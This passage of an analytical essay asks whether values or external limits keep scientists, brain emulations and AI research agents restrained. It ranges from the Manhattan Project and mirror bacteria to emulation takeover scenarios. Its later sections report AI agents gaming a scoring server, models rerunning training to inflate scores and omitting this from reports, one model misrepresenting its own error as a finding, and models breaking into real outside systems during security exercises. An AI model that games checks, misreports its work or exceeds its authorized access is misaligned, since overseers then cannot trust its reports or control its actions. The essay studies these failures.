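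In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat asked others why they had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

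This is one man's memory of people who disagreed with him, and someone who cared about soldiers' lives could reasonably have stayed. But his account is some evidence against expecting curious minds to be safe, because curiosity was a reason to finish the weapon at Los Alamos.

Robert Serber, a physicist who stayed, visited Japan after the bombings and gave a seminar about what he had seen. Oppenheimer scolded him for making the bomb sound like "a benevolent weapon", according to Times Higher Education's *Pure science, no apologies*.

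Refusing to work on the bomb didn't always show restraint. Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos largely because he thought radar mattered more to winning the war.

Other scientists tried to restrain the bomb's use rather than its construction. In June 1945 seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government not to drop it on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, and predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi replied that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

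In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. Only 13% wanted to withhold the bomb from military use altogether. Another 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a chance to surrender, before its full use. The Franck Report is good evidence that the scientists who signed it cared about the consequences, but they had already done most of their work on the bomb, so restraint meant giving up much less than it would have in 1942.

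### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1974, biologists briefly gave up some experiments they wanted to do. They had learned to combine genes from different species, and some worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already postponed some of his experiments because he couldn't be sure he and his staff were safe. That July, he and other scientists published a letter calling for a pause on certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks.

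Many biologists protested, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the pause. The researchers had the skills and no law forbade the work, so this is strong evidence that they didn't stop because they were unable to continue.

The episode is weaker evidence that the researchers acted only out of concern for others. *Trust in Science*, a later analysis of bans on gene editing, quotes Berg as saying that researchers feared public debate would bring ["crippling restrictions"]. They were also protecting themselves, since a dangerous microbe would infect the laboratory staff first. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the roughly 150 scientists who met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 didn't start drafting guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability.

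The US National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. It paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. From then on, fear of punishment could have restrained biologists even if they didn't care about other people. The rules were relaxed as experience showed that the danger was small, and within 20 years most such experiments were unregulated.

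Concern for others could also make people less cautious. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow the fight against cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) quotes him as saying that researchers who believed in this mission should "accept some risk", even if five or ten people died. His argument has the same form as accepting the malaria genie's offer, except that the consequences Black listed included deaths.

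### Mirror bacteria

The researchers who wanted to build mirror bacteria gave up a much larger ambition. Many molecules in living things can be left- or right-handed, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form of DNA and the same form of proteins. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite form of each. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody thought this was cool," one of them, John Glass, told Ornes. The foundation awarded $3 million that year to a group that included Kate Adamala.

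Esvelt began to suspect that such a bacterium could be catastrophic. In 2022 he explained his reasoning to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted leading immunologists and ecologists with the same hope, but none of them could find a mistake. A growing group, eventually including Adamala and Glass, then spent months trying to refute the idea.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) reports that mirror bacteria might escape notice in people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognize invaders partly by the handedness of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them. Even if the first version could survive only in a laboratory, someone could fairly easily engineer a hardier one. Some of the 38 researchers had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, but the group concluded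 that nobody should.

Between 2019 and 2024 the technology improved, money was available, and no rule specifically prohibited the work. The researchers reversed course because they had learned about the harm. We would expect this from people who cared about others, but a germ that could infect almost everyone would also threaten the people who made it. Rotblat's decision is stronger evidence of concern for others, because the American bomb was no danger to him.

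Researchers' good values did not lead to restraint here until somebody looked for the danger. Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in the 1990s that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by ordinary life, but few people followed this up. Glass says that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting.

The sacrifice was also smaller than it sounds, because Adamala and colleagues thought that mirror life was at least a decade away and that chemists could make useful mirror molecules by other means. Researchers disagree much more about work they could do soon. Adamala wants research to stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently. He thinks a living mirror organism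 is far beyond present science.

Institutions have since added limits. UNESCO recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and several American funders refuse to fund the work. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the British funder UKRI only lists mirror biology among topics with a risk of misuse. Advocates of a ban argue in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", because one determined person could build the bacteria once the technology exists. If these rules become law and nobody makes mirror life, historians will have trouble telling whether values or the threat of punishment prevented it.

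### AI staff who asked for brakes

Some people who see a danger in their work keep doing it while asking for a way to slow down. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it too. Willison (2026) reports that the number of signatories later reached 1,324 and that they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

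The signers didn't promise to stop working. Their reasons may include curiosity, concern for their careers, and a willingness to let others decide, all of which Rotblat would have recognized. Nielsen, who came to doubt his own earlier work on AI, describes how painful it is to question research when curiosity is part of who you are.

Competition is another possible explanation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each company scores 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, but if both race, each scores 2 fewer than if both had slowed down. People who care a great deal about safety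 might keep working in that position because they think stopping alone would achieve little.

If researchers could reliably check that rivals had slowed down, that would help to separate these explanations. Staff who had continued only because of competition should agree to slow down, while those driven by money or curiosity would find new reasons to continue. Some pauses can happen despite competition, though. Sam Altman said that OpenAI halted its own model training after its AI agents escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems.

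### Power in the laboratory

Psychologists have tried to observe what people do with fewer limits by making them feel powerful. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a letter E on their forehead. About a third of the first group drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backward to anyone facing them, compared with about one in eight of the second group. The psychologists took this as a sign that power makes people neglect other people's points of view.

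The Many Labs 3 project repeated the experiment in 2016 with more than 3,000 people and found almost no difference. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that "power posing", or standing in an expansive posture, changed their hormone levels and made them take more risks. When other researchers tried it with 200 people, the posture made them feel more powerful but changed neither their hormone levels nor their behavior.

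Experiments that give people real control over money are more relevant. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let students decide how to divide payments between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options took more for themselves at the group's expense. Those who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but less so as the game went on. If this is right, values restrain people who have power, but having power can weaken those values.

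One study with small sums of money can't show what a person would do with great power for years. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of self, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. That would fit the idea that removing limits exposes a person's existing values. However, part of their evidence came from asking people to recall having power, the same technique that failed in the forehead experiment.

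### What harmless careers can't tell us

An ordinary harmless career is weak evidence about values, because it contains few chances to do great harm. Suppose that only 2% of scientists ever get a chance to seize great power without punishment, and that every scientist who gets one would take it. A historian who examined 50 careers would have a 36% chance of finding no abuse. If scientists instead had values that prevented every such abuse, all 50 records would be clean. Finding 50 clean records would therefore favor values over limits by less than 3 to 1.

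A refusal is much better evidence of values when the person clearly had the chance to go ahead. If an uncaring person would refuse one time in ten, perhaps from laziness, and a caring person always would, a single refusal favors caring by 10 to 1. But people remember Joseph Rotblat for leaving the Manhattan Project because hardly anyone else did. His case shows that values can stop a capable scientist when limits don't, but not how many other scientists they would stop.

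Smaller temptations, such as the chance to invent data, are better for judging how common such values are. Most scientists resist inventing data, but that doesn't show that the same values would survive an offer of enormous power.

Limits may also help produce the values. Children learn to consider others while living among people who can punish them and whose help they need, and adults keep practicing this consideration because they still depend on each other. A person who suddenly needed nobody might stay kind for years out of habit, or might change slowly, as the honest leaders did in Bendahan's game. A machine might have good values without ever having needed anyone, but human history contains no examples of values developing that way.

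Nobody could ethically remove a physicist's limits one at a time to find out which ones accounted for the physicist's restraint. Developers can try this with an AI in a simulated laboratory, giving it access to something restricted, then secrecy, then unlimited patience. They will learn much less if the AI realizes that the laboratory isn't real.

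## Whether a sped-up or copied scientist would stay restrained

A thought experiment can remove a scientist's limits one at a time. It starts with an emulation, a software copy of a particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person does. Nobody can make one yet. If the person was trustworthy, the emulation should start out just as trustworthy, so any misbehavior would come from later changes or from a flaw that ordinary life had never exposed.

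### One scientist as software

An emulation of the biologist who left her rival's samples in the freezer would not age, and backups would protect her from accidents. When she got tired, her operators could restart her from a version they saved when she was rested. This would remove the limits of mortality and fatigue even if she ran at normal speed. But she would depend on other people more than ever, because somebody would own the computer and could switch it off.

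A copied scientist's operators could also get to know her better than any employer could. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspecting the software directly, to determine their loyalties. For example, the operators could give a thousand copies a key to the freezer and count how many took the samples. If emulations can suffer, such experiments would be as hard to justify as experiments on a human physicist.

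In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from real life. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave especially well. That suspicion would restrain the emulation much as fear of punishment does, but it would make the tests less informative.

### Ten or a thousand times faster

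The faster the biologist runs, the harder she is to supervise. At ten times human speed, a supervisor who checks her work every Monday has ten weeks of it to read. In the *Introduction* to his book, Hanson predicts that a typical emulation would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human. At that speed, she would live through eleven months while her supervisor slept for eight hours. She would wait what felt like nearly three hours for someone to finish a ten-second remark, and she might come to care less about the opinions of people she could hardly talk to.

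In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that faster researchers could have more time to work on safety. She says the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, the same lead would give a project the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures. She thinks emulation would probably improve humanity's chances but would not be enough by itself, because emulated researchers could also design a more dangerous AI sooner.

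The 4,000 years would help less if the safety measures needed slow experiments. That is also a very long time for anyone to keep the same values. Hanson expects an emulated mind to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience.

### Ten thousand copies

Ten thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. They would also have far more opportunities to do wrong. Suppose the original scientist has a 1 in 100,000 chance each week of a serious lapse, such as secretly starting a forbidden experiment.

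| Who is working | Researcher-years per calendar year | Average time between grave lapses |
|---|---|---|
| One scientist | 1 | 1,900 years |
| One scientist, ten times faster | 10 | 190 years |
| 10,000 copies | 10,000 | 10 weeks |
| 10,000 copies, ten times faster | 100,000 | 1 week |

A group of 100,000 ordinary scientists with the same weekly risk would also average one lapse a week, so copying hasn't made the biologist any worse. But a record that was excellent for one person isn't good enough for 100,000 copies. For them to average one lapse a century, each copy would need a weekly risk of about 1 in 520 million.

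Tests could show with 95% confidence that the weekly risk of a lapse is below the original 1 in 100,000. This takes about 300,000 weeks without a lapse, which the copies could live through in three calendar weeks. Showing that the risk is below the lower figure of 1 in 520 million would take them about 300 calendar years, which is too long to be practical.

It also matters whether the copies lapse separately or together. Suppose no copy ever lapses alone, but about once every 190 years, all 10,000 hear an argument that this particular mind can't resist. The average is still one lapse a week, but no copy is left to notice and object, as the other 9,999 might if only one lapsed.

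Bryan Caplan, another economist, used similar arithmetic against Hanson's forecast on Econlib. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of taking everything humans own, the chance per human year would be around 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what might happen after the emulation era, which he expected to last a year or two.

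### Using the copies to make AI safe

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, claims that 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, could within months do far more alignment research than the field has done so far. In practice, AI agents that behaved like these researchers would do the work. They would build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust, and that successor would build the next, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

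The post describes a demanding "god emperor test", which a system passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could rule the world. According to the post, most people would fail, even ethical ones. One of the writer's college friends, who seemed kind, said he would kill everyone and replace them with a substance designed to feel as much pleasure as possible. But the first AIs that do research might not need to pass the test, because they would only have to follow instructions on year-long research projects similar to those in their training.

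One reader objected that this assumes the problem is already solved, because somebody has to judge whether the research is right. This was also one of Yudkowsky's worries about scientific AI. The number of copies can overstate how much they could achieve. In a year they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work, but each copy would have only ten years of consecutive thought, which may not be enough if each idea depends on the one before. The post mentions this limit but leaves open how much it matters.

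The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that real emulations might have human-like values by default, while developers would have to work out how to give such values to an AI. He supports cautious work on emulation but worries that waiting for it would mean slowing AI development for too long.

Others doubt that a system made of safe researchers would be safe. In another online discussion, one participant argued that a single human-level system might find an important software flaw every couple of months, while thousands of faster ones could find enough flaws to break into almost anything. Someone asked why the systems would start cooperating to do that.

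### Copies that act together

Copies of one person might cooperate unusually well. Shulman argues that competition would favor emulations who don't mind being deleted. An employer could save a copy of a worker when she is most alert, run a fresh duplicate for each short task and delete it afterward, which might multiply her output severalfold. Workers who refused would earn less, and once cheap copying had driven wages down to the cost of running a computer, they would earn too little to keep running. The survivors would form what Shulman calls "superorganisms", groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

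Deletion would also stop values from drifting. Operators could test one version thoroughly, copy it as often as they liked, and replace each copy before experience changed its loyalties. A government could staff its police and army this way, with perhaps one copy watching every other resident. The copies might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

Shulman uses a hypothetical war to show how much restraint depends on the fear of death. A country can destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own people. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its dead members from saved copies, so it might see the loss as no worse than the everyday deletion of its members.

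The same techniques might help keep the peace. Rival superorganisms could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory and regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that nobody could use what they learned to plan an attack. In the Oxford seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied his argument to intelligent software in general.

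Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to maintain than Shulman supposes. Teams and firms manage it much better than nations, and even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits more cheaply. He also argues that if every copy is short-lived and comes from one central version, it may be hard to combine what the copies have learned at different tasks.

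That last objection matters a great deal in research. Shulman proposes saving a new version of a worker after the worker has learned something useful, but a biologist who spends years on one protein can't simply merge with another who spends them on statistics. A laboratory that wanted discoveries would have good reason to let its copies live longer and become more different from one another, which would make them less like a superorganism.

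### Who gets copied

Hanson expects competition to decide which people get copied. In his forecast, most emulations come from about a thousand humans, all workaholics and comparable in exceptionality to Olympic medalists or heads of state. Choosing a thousand people from eight billion takes about 23 bits of selection. Strict selection for output can also favor relentless people, and may do so among the most productive scientists.

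Even so, Hanson thinks emulations would probably be more honest, agreeable and law-abiding than people today. All the copies of one person would form a "clan" that was legally liable for its members' actions, so it would police them to protect its reputation. This could be a strong check as long as courts could punish a whole clan, but it would be much weaker if a clan ran the courts. Hanson also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible in a world of emulations.

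Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Such people might never seize power themselves, but they might leave such decisions to others, as Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had. Many obedient copies would make whoever gave them orders much more dangerous.

### Changing the mind itself

Shulman describes how operators might also alter the biologist's mind. They could try a teaching method or a simulated drug on thousands of copies, keep those that performed best, delete the rest and repeat. Most changes to the brain itself would probably cause impairment or mental illness, but a few might help. A group facing heavy competition might have to adopt a useful change even if doing so risked altering its values.

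Speeding up or copying a scientist removes limits around her, but editing her brain to improve it can destroy the values that made her trustworthy. If each weekly improvement has a 99% chance of leaving those values intact, the chance that they survive a year of improvements is 59%. Operators could go back to an earlier version if they noticed a change, but Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

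It may not even be clear what would count as keeping her values. Ngo points out that there is no canonical way to scale a person up, so somebody would have to decide which changes were growth and which were damage. An unaltered copy of the biologist might be a good judge at first, but she would eventually understand far less than the minds she was judging.

### A random person with a billion copies

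One participant in an online discussion about AI goals combined all these changes by imagining a random modern American running at 1,000 times human speed, copied a billion times and improved every week. In this scenario, the copies effectively run the world after a few years and could easily take full control. The participant then gave gut estimates, for this person and three stranger minds, of the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

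| Mind in this position | Chance that it seizes power | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Random modern American | 90% | 15% |
| Random human from the past 10,000 years | 96% | 25% |
| Intelligent octopus | 98% | 75% |
| Artificial neural network | 98% | 95% |

The participant expected almost any mind to take power, but thought the consequences would depend heavily on its values. The participant based the estimates on a general impression of how powerful people have treated other people and animals, not on data.

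Another participant reversed the octopus example, arguing that if your copies ran a planet of intelligent octopuses, you could let the octopuses live while giving up very little, and you probably would. The first participant replied that factory farming shows how often people with power refuse to make even small concessions, but later admitted to having been a bit too pessimistic.

Someone else argued that people behave well mainly because no human is many times more capable than the rest. The original essayist agreed that this is a major reason people don't wipe each other out, but thought people also often pass up chances to gain power when nobody would catch them. The essayist also expected an enslaved person to take over if that would end the slavery, but didn't think this had much to do with the risk from AI. The American in the story has a grievance that a well-treated volunteer wouldn't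 have, so the 90% figure may reflect forced labor more than speed and copying.

### Whether safe motives have to be human

An emulation would start with human motives, but an AI trained in other ways might have very strange ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that such an AI could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI with strange drives to prefer a world that is worthless to humans, and expect a superintelligent one to bring that world about.

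Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have strange motives, but this only implies that they will behave strangely in some situations, not necessarily those where they could seize power. Image classifiers can mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, yet they classify most new pictures correctly. He thinks the argument for doom assumes that developers must build something they could trust with absolute power, though it would be risky to trust a human with that too.

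Carlsmith would rather have an AI that simply refuses certain actions. An honest person refuses to lie without trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty is probably safe too. He concedes that an AI pursuing long-term results might search for ways around its rules, so the rules would have to block enough of those workarounds.

He would also avoid making all the changes in the thought experiment at once. If you had thoroughly tested an emulation and were about to give it a more powerful position, it would be a bad time to also give it an intelligence-enhancing drug, because it would no longer be the mind you had tested.

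*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, but it says that nobody knows what code would produce the necessary good motives. An emulation would avoid this problem by inheriting human motives. It would also inherit human resentment, which could be dangerous in a mind that people copied, tested and deleted at will.

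### Ten thousand reviewers with one blind spot

The biologist's values and habits would carry over completely at the moment of copying. Each copy would still feel uneasy about taking the samples and still keep a proper notebook. But she would need other people less. If she lacked a chemist or a lawyer, a few copies could spend some subjective years learning the job. She would also never have to retire, so she might keep newcomers out of her specialty far longer than an eminent human could.

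Her copies couldn't easily replace independent criticism. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. Three independent reviewers would all miss it about 3% of the time, but three fresh copies with the same blind spot would all miss it 30% of the time. Andrew Wiles needed a referee to find the gap in his proof, and a copy of Wiles might have accepted the same step. Hanson also expects clans of copies to discourage arguments between their members and to favor their own, which could make their experts less reliable.

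Copying 100 different scientists 100 times each would be safer than copying one scientist 10,000 times. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would lead to disaster. If the operators copy only one person, there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 researchers have the flaw. If they copy 100 people, some of the researchers will almost certainly be flawed, but probably only around 500, and the other 9,500 or so could stop them.

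Copies of one person could also become better critics by living apart for years, reading different books and working on different problems. But their values could change along with their opinions. Operators who delete copies early, as Shulman suggests, would keep the values they had tested but lose most of the disagreement that might have exposed a mistake.

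## How AI systems behave when they do research

AI companies already run many copies of one model on the same research problem, which nobody can yet do with a scientist. The copies don't tire and have no careers to lose. If fatigue, career concerns and the inability to be copied are what keep human researchers harmless, these systems should already show some of the behavior Yudkowsky fears, at least on hard enough tasks. But the systems have other limits, since people control the computers they run on, and the systems are still worse than good researchers at much of the work.

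### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2022, Ngo included the Riemann hypothesis in a list of tasks used to ask where danger begins. The hypothesis is the conjecture that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 helper agents. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, 30 looked for new ones without success, and most of the rest checked the arguments. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6%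 to 67.2%.

Sumner, who couldn't follow the mathematics, mostly sent Claude variants of "keep going". These messages seem to have helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. On Yudkowsky's view, we should expect to find persistence behind a great result, and in this case some of the persistence came from Sumner.

The successful proof, in November, needed a mathematician's guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge explains how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then went well ahead of him. Its most startling suggestion was to chain together √X copies of one construction in an argument about the numbers up to X, or 1,000 copies when X is a million. The work took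 about six weeks. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it, as roughly 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them.

The proof took an enormous amount of optimization, because hardly any sequence of 17 million lines is a valid proof. But the scope was small, since the work needed computers, earlier mathematics and a proof checker, and nobody had to give anything up. The work also had a clear stopping point, when the proof was complete.

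This supports Ngo's position, at least for mathematics. It does little to weaken Yudkowsky's, because he had conceded that a theorem-prover might be safe. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says he now expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

A computer can score some problems in AI safety too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same difficulty if they have to supervise systems abler than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

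gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student it trains is right 70% of the time, and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, the method has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible score.

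Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on questions about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. The team then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces, a shared forum, and a server that scored their answers. The agents recovered 97% in five days and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked for 112. The people were also adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could submit answers an unlimited number of times, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

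The agents' methods carried over to new subjects to some extent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics questions and 47% on coding questions, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened results on coding. Anthropic found no significant improvement when it tried one of the methods on a full-sized Claude model.

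The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. On the coding questions, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs. Agents also changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were right. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, they rationed their submissions and kept using such tricks.

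This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that one general ability serves both purposes. A resourceful researcher would also run a program to see whether it works, and only the rules of the experiment made it cheating. It is also a clear example of Goodhart's law, because the agents went beyond the spirit of the task to raise a score. But the tricks relied on data and a server that the researchers had provided, and Wen and colleagues describe no attempt to gain more computers or prevent a shutdown.

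The agents got worse results when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because agents left to themselves tested an idea using little compute before committing to training that needed much more. That fits Soares's argument that nobody can write out a research plan in advance. It also gives developers a reason to control agents less. But the agents still needed to be directed to different starting points. Otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas, much as Kitcher's chemists would if they all followed the same evidence.

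In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, though each researcher had at most eight hours, which is a short time for research. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't help.

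All of this concerns problems with a reliable score. Anthropic chose its problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and most alignment problems are less so. Agents on these tasks look like strong optimizers with a narrow scope.

### First attempts and borrowed ideas

The same kind of system looks much less driven when its work can't be scored automatically. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings.

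Accepting a first attempt resembles Simon's satisficing, but a satisficer stops when the result meets a standard, and these models stopped before meeting Epoch's. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A model that can't recognize a poor draft has no reason to write another. So this mildness probably comes from weak judgment rather than a preference for modest results, and better judgment could remove it, much as Taylor and colleagues warned.

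*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of weak judgment from an earlier round of the study, in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their work, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models, though its own mistake had caused them. The two best models in that round averaged 65%. If the rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so whatever safety comes from poor judgment may not last long.

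Epoch also tested whether two AI models could invent a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours on a specialized processor. After an adjustment for speed, the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gains, apparently by copying older techniques, and the other achieved none.

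When these two models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Their notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well. Its final write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and the other model's didn't mention them.

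Choosing the best of many runs exploits the optimizer's curse, because that run will look good even if the method does nothing. Human scientists do similar things, and about half of the Dutch researchers surveyed admitted to frequent questionable practices. A scientist who exaggerates may get a job or a prize, but the models had no careers to advance, so either their training had taught them to raise scores or they had learned the habits of human papers along with the style.

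This behavior fits poorly with both sides' views. Yudkowsky expects a capable system to keep acting on the world until it gets the result, but these systems stopped trying to make the discovery and tried to look as if they had made it. Ngo hoped for AI that could do useful research before it became dangerous, and a system is less useful than he hoped if every claim it makes needs checking.

### A society of research agents

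*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment that bears on the claim that institutions keep science in order. For twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents. The people supplied topics, budgets and equipment but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents posted their studies on a shared server, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal.

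Some of Merton's norms appeared without anyone imposing them. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected something in their own work before publishing it, often within hours. Most of the experiments were on small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code, which is much easier than repeating a study of mice. A scientist who expects a check within hours has little to gain from exaggerating.

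A society of AI scientists produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so the society was less varied than its size suggests, and many agents probably shared the same blind spots.

Working in a group doesn't always improve agents' behavior, either. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, found that teams of agents with a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The research society rewarded agents for finding each other's mistakes, while a team with one goal may have no member whose job is to object. Drexler's proposal depends on that difference, since he wanted rival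 systems to criticize each plan.

### Harm to outside systems

The most serious evidence comes from cybersecurity tests rather than from science. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In each run, one model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

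The company at first attributed the incidents mainly to faulty equipment and honest confusion, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later changed its mind and identified two faults in the models: recklessness (continuing with a task even when doing so could cause harm) and biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the work to continue).

Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5's work from various points and altered what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that harm was more likely but continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Commitment to the task seems to have distorted the model's judgment. In Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, engineers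 and managers similarly came to accept each new sign of damage.

The other models behaved somewhat better. One stopped its attack when it realized its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. Another knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. That model became much less likely to continue when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. In the fourth incident, an early version of an older model tried to abandon the task, found that it couldn't, and then did its damage.

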